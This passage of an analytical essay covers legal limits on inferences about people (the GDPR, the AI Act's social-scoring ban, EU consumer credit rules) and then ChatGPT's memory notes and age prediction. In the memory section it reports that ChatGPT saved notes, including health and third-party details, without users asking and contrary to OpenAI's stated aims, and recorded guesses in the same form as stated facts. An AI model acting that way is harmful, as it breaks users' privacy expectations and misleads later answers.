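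A stored note counts as her personal data even though the company wrote it, so she can ask for it, just as CK could ask for the credit profile that the agency had generated. If the model adapts its answer without recording a guess, the company may have nothing to give her except the conversation, which she has already seen.

The rules on sensitive data do not depend on how serious the effects are, so they might cover a guess about depression that changed only the tone of a reply. It is less clear whether they apply if the guess was never written down. The Lithuanian case concerned declarations that anyone could read online, whereas an unrecorded guess might leave no trace that a user or regulator could find.

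## The right to reasonable inferences and the ban on social scoring: rules on which inferences may be used

CK could make the credit agency explain how it had used her address, but the GDPR did little to help her argue that an address should not count at all. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right for people in her position, under which a company would have to show that its inferences were reasonable. The EU has not created that right, but its AI Act has since banned some kinds of scoring, and a new directive on consumer credit limits what lenders may take into account.

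### Why explanations were not enough

Wachter and Mittelstadt describe inferences as "economy class" personal data, since people have weaker rights over what a company concludes about them than over the facts they gave it. They trace this partly to two judgments of the CJEU. In 2014 the court considered whether applicants for Dutch residence permits could see the legal analysis behind the decisions on their cases. It held that the facts in the analysis, such as nationality and religion, were personal data, but the analysis itself was not. In 2017 it ruled on a case brought by Peter Nowak, an exam candidate. Under the court's reasoning, he could check whether his script was complete but could not dispute how the examiner had assessed it. In both cases the court left disagreements about the assessment to other bodies, such as a higher court or the exam authorities.

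This works when there is another body with rules to apply. An immigration court, for example, can check whether an official followed immigration law. But apart from discrimination law and some rules for particular industries, few laws govern how private companies judge their customers. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore fear that the right to contest a decision under Article 22 will be "an empty shell". A customer could get a refusal reversed because the company had her date of birth wrong, but not because it had drawn an unreasonable conclusion from the correct date. The 2025 judgment in CK's case gave people a better explanation to use in a challenge, but it didn't set a standard that the decision itself must meet.

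The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly and to use only data relevant to their purpose. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the relevance rule seems to cover only the data a company collects, and that the company chooses its own purpose, often very vaguely.

### Which inferences would need a justification

The proposed right would apply only to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to do so later. It is also high-risk if a company uses it for an important decision and it is hard to verify because it is a prediction or an opinion. The decision must be as serious as those that Article 22 covers, but it does not have to be fully automated.

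The 2019 paper mostly treats either condition as enough, though it leaves the question open. In a summary on an Oxford law blog, Wachter and Mittelstadt join the two with "and", which would make the right much narrower. A shop that correctly guessed a customer's pregnancy would then owe her no justification, because a test can verify a pregnancy. Requiring only one condition seems better, since an inference can do harm because it is true.

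A company could still experiment with new methods, but it would have to justify a high-risk inference before using it at scale. It would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

A lender that marks people down for shopping at night might meet the last of these requirements with a study like the one by Berg and colleagues. The others would be harder to meet. To show that shopping records are an acceptable basis, the lender would have to weigh the damage to applicants' privacy and reputation against the benefit of using the records. Wachter and Mittelstadt do not think a company should make that judgement alone. To show relevance, the lender would need to explain why the hour of a purchase should affect a loan. At a minimum,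 it would have to disclose what it meant to infer, how far it relied on proxies for sensitive traits, and any counterintuitive link between the data and the conclusion.

Germany once had a similar rule for credit scoring. From 2010, a section of its data protection law required scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. It also barred companies from predicting someone's behaviour from her address alone, and required them to tell her if they used her address at all. The section would have addressed part of CK's complaint if she had lived in Germany while it was in force.

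After a decision, a person could challenge the inference behind it as unreasonable and use that to contest the decision. The night-time shopper still could not prove that she would repay, but she could dispute the grounds for the prediction by arguing that the lender had tested its model on very different customers or had no good reason to consider when she shopped.

Wachter and Mittelstadt also deny that an inference becomes reasonable because people have come to expect it. European data protection authorities have linked fairness to what people reasonably expect, but a practice can become normal without anyone justifying it. So a lender could not defend its night-time rule merely by showing that every other lender has one.

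### Objections to the proposal

Mainz's Inference Principle conflicts with part of this right. Under the principle, anyone may infer anything from information they obtained legitimately, so a company should not have to justify an invasive inference that it never uses. Most of the proposal is still compatible with the principle, because it mainly concerns companies that use inferences to make decisions. Someone who accepts the principle could keep the condition about important decisions and drop the one about privacy.

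The right to reasonable inferences could also conflict with freedom of expression. Suppose a newspaper runs a model over property records and infers that a minister has an undeclared income. The inference damages his reputation, so the paper might have to justify its method before it could investigate other politicians in the same way. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that lawmakers must balance the right against free expression and the freedom to run a business. They also quote the American judge Richard Posner, who thought others have a legitimate interest in exposing people who misrepresent their character. An exemption for journalism would protect the newspaper. A credit agency might also claim free expression by calling its score an opinion, but its claim is weaker because it sells the score to companies that use it to turn people away.

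Companies would also have to pay to test and document their models. The right would cover inferences they receive from others, so a small shop might have to justify a score that it bought from an agency and could not inspect. Some companies would probably stop using unusual data, which would hurt people like the German furniture buyers whose online habits had made up for a poor credit bureau score.

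The proposal is weakest on who decides what is reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt want a dialogue between companies, the people they judge and society, and suggest that it could form part of the impact assessments the GDPR already requires, if outsiders reviewed them. But they may not agree. Only a minority of the Americans whom Kiviat surveyed thought it fair for car insurers to use credit records, yet most states allow it. The answer would depend on whether a company had to satisfy the majority or a statistician. Courts could decide case by case, though CK's experience suggests that this would take years.

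### What the AI Act bans

Legislators can also settle some of these questions in advance. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred and predicted ones. Such a system is illegal if its score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

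The ban on social scoring applies to private companies as well as governments. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, the European Commission says that a company can break the rule by using a score that another organisation produced. On the Commission's reading, adding a human reviewer does not avoid the ban if the score still plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. The treatment also need not cause any particular harm, so singling someone out for a fraud check can be enough.

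Several of the guidelines' examples concern data that seem irrelevant. A welfare agency may not use someone's internet connection or their spouse's nationality to estimate whether they are committing benefit fraud. In another example, a credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether someone should get a housing loan. In a third, a life insurer obtains customers' spending data from a bank, and an AI system uses it to recommend higher premiums or refusals. A further example concerns proportion. A city scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from some of them partly because they returned library books late.

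The guidelines say little about how to tell whether data are related to a decision. Their examples suggest that a statistical correlation is not enough, because they object to data with "no apparent connection" to the purpose. This comes close to banning what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive rules, at least when those rules lead to worse treatment. American-style credit scores in car insurance would be hard to defend on this reading, since regulators argued for years about what the connection was. But a company can usually invent a plausible connection, so the ban may favor companies with a convincing explanation over those with a good reason for using the data.

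In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the company to show that its scoring is legitimate, including where its data came from and why any worse treatment is proportionate. A regulator does not have to prove that the data are unrelated. The company's explanation resembles the justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed, but the company gives it to an authority during an inspection, and customers may never see it. The guidelines are not binding, so the CJEU could read the ban differently.

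### Scoring that stays lawful

The ban does not cover most ordinary scoring. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, banks can still score borrowers on relevant financial data if they do not treat them disproportionately. Companies can look for fraud in transaction records, and an online shop can offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return things. Advertisers can use people's preferences to choose which adverts to show them, if other laws allow it.

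Car insurers can also charge more for speeding that a tracking device has recorded, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. The guidelines describe a customer whose policy is priced on her driving and who presumably knows about the device. A European version of the General Motors case, in which drivers did not know that insurers would get their data, would be harder to classify, because the data would be relevant to the decision but come from a different setting.

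The guidelines often avoid this difficulty by referring to other laws. If a company follows a law that specifies which data are relevant to a certain kind of decision, its scoring will probably be lawful. This helps only where such a law exists, as one now does for consumer loans.

### The limits on data about borrowers

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, they must use relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may not use special category data, such as data about health, or obtain information from social networks. They also may not rely on her credit history alone.

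A European bank that wanted to use the furniture shop's ten signs for personal loans would have to argue that a customer's spelling or email provider is an economic circumstance. It might point out that the preamble mentions her "propensity" to repay as well as her ability. But the directive also requires lenders to verify the information appropriately, using independent documents where necessary. A bank can verify a salary with a payslip, but it would learn nothing about a customer's finances by verifying that she shopped at 3 am.

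If the assessment involved any automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and have a person review the decision, though the review does not have to result in a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR gives similar rights only when the whole decision is automated.

The directive entered into force in November 2023. The European Parliament's *Consumer credits* gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for writing it into national law and 20 November 2026 as the date from which the rules apply. But a directive works mainly through national laws, and not every country has one ready. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported on 22 November 2026 that implementation still varied. In Germany, Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* tells consumers that the new law also covers small loans and buy-now-pay-later schemes. Spain had not passed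 its reform by the deadline, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). The European Commission had given it two months to do so at the start of October, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa* (2026). Until Spain acts, a borrower there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private bank.

### Pricing life insurance by shopping habits

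Suppose a life insurer obtains two years of a customer's card payments from her bank. Its AI model finds that she often buys takeaways late at night and rarely visits a greengrocer. In these invented figures, 2 in 1,000 people of her age die each year, but 3 in 1,000 of those with her habits do. The insurer therefore expects to pay out €600 a year on her €200,000 policy instead of €400, and charges her €200 more. Actuarial fairness would support this, but the European rules and the 2019 proposal use other criteria.

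| Rule | Does it apply? | What the answer depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | It would | Whether the insurer can justify the data, their relevance and its method | Uncertain |
| AI Act's ban on social scoring | Yes | Whether card payments are related to life insurance, and whether the surcharge is proportionate | Probably illegal |
| Consumer Credit Directive | No, because this is not a loan | Which data the directive allows | No limit on the use of card payments |

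Under the proposed right, the inference would be high-risk on both grounds, because nobody can verify the prediction now and it suggests something about her health. The insurer could probably show that its method was reliable, and diet has a plausible effect on how long people live. It would find it harder to explain why her bank payments are an acceptable basis for an insurance premium. She could also reply that she buys the takeaways for her father, which would show that her purchases don't reflect her own diet, even if the model's statistics were sound.

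The answer is clearer under the AI Act, because the European Commission's guidelines use almost the same case as an example of illegal scoring. It would be less clear if the model had counted cigarette purchases, which are obviously relevant because life insurers commonly ask applicants whether they smoke. As worded, the ban depends on whether the two social contexts are related, and buying tobacco by card is no more related to buying life insurance than any other card purchase is. The guidelines put more weight on whether the data are relevant to the purpose, which would help the insurer. The CJEU may eventually have to choose between these readings.

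The Consumer Credit Directive would apply if the bank used the same payments to decide on a personal loan. The bank could count her spending on takeaways as an expense, but it could not lower her score because her diet suggested illness, since that would be health data. The directive also bars insurers from using a borrower's cancer diagnosis for insurance linked to a loan once a set period has passed since her treatment ended. Each country sets that period, up to a maximum of 15 years. It is unclear whether this rule would stop an insurer from inferring a past cancer from her purchases.

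The directive is the easiest of the three to apply, because a lender can read what it may use, but it covers only the decision it was written for. The proposed right would cover far more decisions, but the insurer and its customers would not know whether an inference was allowed until someone ruled on it.

Telling the customer in advance would not by itself make the surcharge lawful. The ban has no exception for companies that warn people, and Wachter and Mittelstadt do not accept that an inference is justified because people expect it. The insurer would have a better case if it offered a discount to customers who chose to share their grocery receipts for that purpose, since the data would then come from the insurance relationship. But under the guidelines, rewarding some people can mean treating others less favourably, and customers who kept their receipts private would pay more.

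## ChatGPT's memory: what an assistant records about its user

The life insurer in the last example had to get its customer's card payments from her bank. A company that runs an AI assistant gets personal information directly from users, who describe their jobs, illnesses and families when they ask the assistant for help. ChatGPT turns some of this into notes and uses them in later conversations. Most of the notes repeat what users said, but some are conclusions about the users.

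### How the notes worked

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself", as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) put it. Either way, the model passed a short sentence, such as "User likes Nirvana", to a tool named "bio", which saved it to the user's account.

When the user began another conversation, ChatGPT could add the saved notes to the text the model reads with the new question. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how stored notes distort later answers, many assistants include every note. The model would then read a note about someone's health even when she asked for a spreadsheet formula. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, may extract its notes at the end of a session instead of during it.

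### What 2,050 notes contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the notes ChatGPT had kept on 80 users in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The users had obtained their histories through the GDPR's right of access, on which CK also relied, and donated them for research. They belonged to a larger group that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through the research platform Prolific between July 2025 and January 2026. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

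Dash and colleagues found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations that produced these notes, ChatGPT wrote one after about one message in eleven. The researchers used a keyword search to find requests and OpenAI's model GPT-4o to label the content. They then labelled small samples by hand to check the model's labels.

| What they found | Share of notes | Average agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers |
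|---|---|---|
| No request from the user | 96% | not applicable |
| Personal data | 28% | 74% |
| Special category data | 7% | 74% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 93% |
| Stated or paraphrased by the user | 77% | 94% |

The researchers counted a note as requested if the user's message contained a term such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and only 84 notes qualified. This search would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and might wrongly count "how do I save this file?", but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a majority of unrequested notes. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in several languages, allowed for misspellings, and still found no request behind more than 95% of notes. Their 1,057 users were apparently the same volunteers whose age and gender a model had guessed in the experiment by Zaman and Garimella. Garimella, in *What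 does ChatGPT remember about you?*, put the figure at 99.4% for 12,112 notes, which probably came from much the same group. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes saved notes as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip, but in practice ChatGPT often saved notes in response to much weaker cues.

The figures for personal data are less certain. The two researchers who labelled 100 English notes agreed with each other 88% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with them less often. Errors at that rate could make the 7% figure much too high or too low. The 28% figure also seems to rest on a narrower definition of personal data than the GDPR's. Under the GDPR, a note tied to someone's account would normally be personal data even if it recorded only her taste in music, but GPT-4o evidently looked for identifying details in the note's text. Of the participants with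 notes, 54% had at least one containing special category data, and 35% had at least one about health.

Some of the psychological notes were intimate. One recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure when making big career decisions. But nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes recorded a desire, which the researchers define to include preferences. A wish for answers in bullet points would fit that definition, so the study does not show that half the notes were intimate. Garimella found that about 65% of notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working.

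The participants were heavy users of ChatGPT, mostly under 45 and nearly three-quarters male, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. They had agreed to share their conversations for a few dollars. People with more private conversations may have been less willing to share them. If so, the study understates how much sensitive material ChatGPT saves. The study covers one assistant, and the researchers did not test how the notes changed later answers.

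### Recording a statement and recording a conclusion

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users had said, but they define this figure as the average share of a note's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier notes. When they compared each note only with the message that prompted it, the overlap fell to 47%. A note can reuse someone's words to make a different claim, and a mistaken early note can make a later one look well supported.

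Their other test is more informative. They asked GPT-4o whether each note followed from the user's history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. About 470 notes went beyond what the user had said. Some of these were probably true, because GPT-4o could not see users' uploaded files. One "unsupported" note, for instance, gave the name of a user who had attached a file when asking for a cover letter.

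ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for bands like Nirvana. He may well have liked them, but he could have been making a playlist for a friend. Another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. That follows more closely from the request, though he had not said that either.

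ChatGPT's memory made it harder to separate memory from inference, as Monteiro and her colleagues do, because it stored stated facts and inferences in the same form. The inferred entry "User likes Nirvana" looks just like a note of something the user said, so a model processing it months later has no way to identify it as a guess.

Even an accurate record can become misleading after the conversation ends. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. Someone who mentions during a bad week that she keeps forgetting things might later get answers written for a person with a memory disorder.

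Most of the notes involved no surprising deduction. As with Samaritans Radar, people mainly could not foresee what would happen to their words afterwards. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of users thought an assistant's memory ended with the conversation, and some started new chats to reset it. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) cites a study in which most users found that what ChatGPT had retained violated their expectations. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI can use memories to choose adverts for people who allow it, which users have even less reason to expect.

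Garimella found that 703 notes contained identifying details about people other than the user, including children's names, the behaviour of former partners and colleagues' opinions of the user. More than a quarter of the users with notes had at least one such note. A former partner cannot open the user's settings to see what ChatGPT has recorded about him, and he probably does not know the note exists.

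### What OpenAI said about sensitive information

OpenAI said in its 2024 announcement that it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user asked it to. Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's help page still contained a similar statement in January 2026.

The notes they studied are hard to reconcile with this. If 7% contained special category data, there were about 140 such notes, most concerning health. Users had asked for only 84 notes of any kind. So even if every request was for a sensitive note, ChatGPT would have written more than 50 other sensitive notes unprompted. Some of the labels behind that estimate are no doubt wrong, but Garimella's examples are difficult to dismiss. They include lists of drugs with their doses, a fertility treatment, a mortgage in arrears, and a database password that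 a student had typed while asking for homework help. Garimella used a model to label the notes, did the analysis in a few hours and warns that it may contain errors. The most sensitive group made up only 0.7% of the notes.

OpenAI could reply that it promised to take steps and did not guarantee the outcome. Remembering health information can also help the user. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth because of lab results the woman had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. This is a good argument for letting people save their medical history, but ChatGPT could ask them before saving it.

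OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of autumn 2026, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. It recommends a temporary chat without personalisation to anyone who wants to avoid this. OpenAI's health privacy policy says that conversations that use connected health accounts can also create memories. In effect, users now have to keep such details out of memory themselves.

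### Rewording a question before ChatGPT saves it

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield to predict what ChatGPT would note about a user from a new message. They gave openly available models examples of users' messages and the notes ChatGPT had written about those users. The tool is meant to warn the user if the predicted note is sensitive and suggest a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

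The researchers judged about four in five predictions to be very similar to the real notes. They tested the rewording on only 36 messages. GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded versions as less closely tied to the user than the originals, and the researchers judged that about nine in ten would still get a useful answer. People probably need help with rewording, since most participants in Wang and her colleagues' study failed when they tried to do it themselves.

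However, the test only determined which of two wordings was more private. It did not show that the more private wording would stop ChatGPT from writing a note or a model from inferring the fact. Many people who ask how to quit cannabis use it, so a model could still infer that the user does. The request "Give me bands like Nirvana" is as impersonal as the tool's suggestions, but ChatGPT still wrote a note about the user. Rewording can also remove information the answer depends on, such as the test results of a woman who fears she has diabetes.

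### What users can now see and change

ChatGPT's memory at first consisted only of saved notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which goes through past chats in the background and picks out information for later use. Dash and colleagues counted only the notes saved by the bio tool, so their figures may leave out some of the information ChatGPT was already using. In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing the saved notes with a new version of dreaming, starting with paying users in the United States.

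The new system revises its notes as time passes. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This should leave fewer outdated notes. But the system combines material from many conversations, so a user who finds a mistake may struggle to work out what caused it.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and type in corrections. Some answers also list sources, such as a past chat, a file or an email. Where the option is available, users can return to the older list of saved notes. OpenAI's help page explains that removing something completely takes more effort.

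| What the user does | What happens | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved note | ChatGPT stops using the note | The original chat, and a log of the note for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves her history | Any separate note saved from it |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising answers from memory, apart from limited safety uses | Past chats, which it can draw on if she turns memory on again |
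| Starts a temporary chat | ChatGPT creates no memories from it | Existing memories, which it can use unless she chooses otherwise at the start |

Other assistants have similar features. *What should AI forget?* lists a Google help page on how Gemini personalises answers from past chats. *Causal Memory Policy* says that commercial assistants normally include controls for inspecting and deleting stored information.

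These controls give people more power over a visible note than CK had over her credit score. Once a user finds the note "User likes Nirvana", she can delete it without having to show that she dislikes the band or that the inference was unreasonable.

### What a list of notes leaves out

OpenAI acknowledges that the summary is incomplete and may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The list of sources under an answer may be incomplete too. A user may also see notes that had no effect on her answers because, as *Causal Memory Policy* points out, an assistant may store a note and never retrieve it.

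Neither list is designed to show what the model infers from the current conversation. The model in Zaman and Garimella's experiment had no notes to work from, so a model could make the same guesses about the gender and country of a user whose memory page is empty. If an answer draws on a user's old chat about sick leave, the sources might show her that chat, but not the model's conclusion that she is often ill.

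A saved note lasts longer than a passing guess, but the user has some chance of finding it, which complicates the case against saving notes. If OpenAI stopped saving conclusions and let the model draw them again each time, the memory page would show people fewer entries to correct. Someone who deletes a note that she is a nurse, then asks for help with a ward rota, has probably told the model her job again. She can correct a wrong guess during the conversation only if something in the answer reveals it.

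## ChatGPT's age prediction: overriding what users say about themselves

OpenAI also estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, and it can act on the estimate even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up. She can look up the estimate in her settings, unlike most of what a model infers during a conversation. If it wrongly puts her under 18, she can prove her age with a passport.

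In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but wants to treat adults like adults. It therefore has to tell the two groups apart, and asking for a date of birth is not enough because a fifteen-year-old can enter a false one.

### What the system looks at

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and their stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics they discuss. Each of these reveals little alone, since plenty of adults are awake at midnight or ask about algebra, but together they can indicate a user's age.

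If a user says she is between 13 and 17, OpenAI accepts this and immediately gives her the teenage version of ChatGPT. If she says she is an adult, the system treats that as one of several signs of her age. This difference is sensible because teenagers have an obvious reason to claim to be older, while few adults have any reason to claim to be teenagers.

Even if an adult gives her true date of birth, as OpenAI asks, the system may classify her as a minor months later because its prediction can change. OpenAI also says it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

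### What an adult loses in the teenage version

In August 2026 OpenAI named the teenage version ChatGPT for Teens and added more features (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It shows no adverts, may remind users to take a break, and suggests a tutoring mode to those who seem to want their homework done for them. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some emergencies, but cannot read the conversations.

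An adult mistaken for a teenager could tolerate most of these restrictions, but some would matter to her. In Altman's example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. A novelist whom the system takes for sixteen could therefore lose its help with a chapter about suicide.

Altman also said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. OpenAI would then be acting on guesses about both the user's age and their state of mind. If it got the age wrong, the police might visit an adult who had expected to talk in private, and correcting the age later would not undo the visit.

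### How an adult gets out

When the system moves an account from the adult version to the teenage one, OpenAI sends the user an email and shows her a prompt in ChatGPT. Her account stays active. She can check her age category in her settings, but she cannot change it by editing her date of birth. To change it, she has to verify her age with Persona, an outside company.

Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. The document must show her name, photograph and date of birth, though she may cover its number. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives neither, but it receives her date of birth or an estimate of her age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* had reported that Persona sent back only a yes or a no, so OpenAI now seems to receive more data than some users may have understood.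 Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

Not every account can use this procedure. OpenAI says that adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but that other users must check whether the option is available to them. For a while, its mobile apps showed the option to people who could not use it. The settings do not offer verification to accounts that the system already treats as adult, so an adult who wants to verify her age in advance may have to wait until the system misclassifies her. She can email OpenAI to object to its use of her data for age prediction, but the help page doesn't explain what happens then.

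The system can also make the opposite mistake and move a teenager to the adult version too early. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells teenagers who are notified of such a move to check their age category and verify their age if they can. Few sixteen-year-olds will do so promptly, so complaints will reveal far more about adults wrongly restricted than about minors wrongly treated as adults.

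### How often the system is wrong

OpenAI admitted in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. Its announcements and help page give no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic chats, which the company postponed indefinitely in March 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT every week, so the system would have missed about 12 million if that rate applied to all of them, though some had presumably given their real age. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's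 adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

The evidence that adults have been wrongly restricted is only anecdotal. In November 2025, while OpenAI was still testing the feature, PiunikaWeb (2025) described a thread with hundreds of upvotes by an adult whom the system had flagged. Another subscriber asked why paying by credit card did not prove that he was an adult. TechRadar found similar complaints from adult subscribers after the wider launch. These reports show that the mistake happens but not how often, because people are more likely to post when the system gets their age wrong.

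Even a low error rate would affect many people. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if 100 million are minors, at least 900 million are adults. Suppose the system catches 88% of the minors and wrongly restricts 1% of the adults, a rate invented for this example. It would then restrict 88 million minors and at least 9 million adults. If it wrongly restricted 5% of the adults, adults would make up about a third of everyone in the teenage version.

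In the most careful outside test, the system missed signs that a user was a minor. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies. Evidently, not all information passes between the model that answers and the system that classifies the account.

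Common Sense Media used only a few accounts, all in one part of California, and its testers wrote during school hours as well as after school, which might have made them look older. A longer history might also have changed the result. Fowler (2026), a member of the same organisation, replies in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a week is a long time for a child to go without protection. The result also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt, because a user saying she is 13 should raise some doubt, whatever age she gave at the start.

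### How sure OpenAI needs to be

A company that wants to protect minors has good reason to restrict even people who are probably adults. How good the reason is depends on how much worse it is to treat a minor as an adult than to restrict an adult.

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, M the harm from failing to restrict a minor, and A the harm from wrongly restricting an adult. Leaving the account unrestricted does harm only if the user is a minor, so its expected harm is p × M. The expected harm of restricting it is (1 − p) × A. Restricting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which happens when p is greater than A ÷ (A + M).

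Suppose that missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 accounts that each have a 10% probability of belonging to a minor, ten belong to minors and 90 to adults. Leaving them all unrestricted does 10 × 9 = 90 units of harm, and restricting them all does 90 × 1 = 90, so the two choices are equally bad. The ratios in the table are illustrative, and OpenAI's announcements do not include its own.

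| How many times worse it is to miss a minor | Threshold | Adults among 100 accounts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 25% | 75 |
| 9 | 10% | 90 |
| 19 | 5% | 95 |

With a threshold of a 10% chance of being under 18, nine in ten of the people just above it are adults. The share of adults among all restricted users will be lower, since many minors will score far higher. When an adult gets an email telling her that she may be under 18, the system may have put the chance that she is an adult at almost 90% and restricted her anyway. OpenAI need not think that she lied about her date of birth, and the email would be less insulting if it said so.

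The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If 3 in 100 of the accounts that the system scores at 10% belong to minors, it will restrict 97 adults to protect three minors, far more adults than the company meant to accept.

The values in the formula are also harder to settle than they look. M is the harm that restricting a minor would prevent, which depends on how well the teenage version works. If that version prevented only a third of the harm, M would fall from 9 to 3 and the threshold would rise to 25%. Common Sense Media ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play both times. When a prompt warranted a referral to crisis support, it recommended a trusted adult 94% of the time, up from 87%, but named a crisis hotline 23% of the time, down from 33%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the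 meantime, and the test did not compare teenagers' accounts with adults', so we cannot tell from it how much protection a minor loses by being treated as an adult.

OpenAI also applies one age estimate to many different measures, and a single threshold will be too high for some of them and too low for others. Suggesting a break barely inconveniences a user who turns out to be an adult, so a 5% chance that she is a minor might justify it. Calling the police because she seems suicidal and might be fifteen should require much more confidence about her age, or the same evidence of danger that would justify calling them for an adult.

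### Why this inference is easier to defend than a credit score

OpenAI uses the inference mainly to protect the person it is about. The restricted version is supposed to benefit the teenager who is placed in it, whereas insurers charge drivers with poor credit more so that other drivers can pay less. The danger is serious enough to justify some mistakes in predicting age. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fed users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide.

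Samaritans Radar also tried to protect people, but it alerted a person's followers without telling that person. OpenAI tells the user, and in ordinary cases nobody else needs to know. The exception is OpenAI's plan to contact parents or the authorities, which is closer to what Radar did.

Age can also be checked now, whereas no one can yet check whether the night-time shopper will repay a loan. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can prove her age with a passport, without having to dispute or understand what the system inferred from the times she uses ChatGPT. OpenAI then restores her access. She may have lost a few days of full use, which is a small harm compared with being refused a mortgage.

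OpenAI has also published a help page that lists the kinds of signal it uses. Users who read it have reason to think that the time of day they use ChatGPT matters, though few will read it before the system restricts them. OpenAI does not explain on the page how much each signal counts, and Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the experts it interviewed wanted the company to be more open about how its safety mechanisms work.

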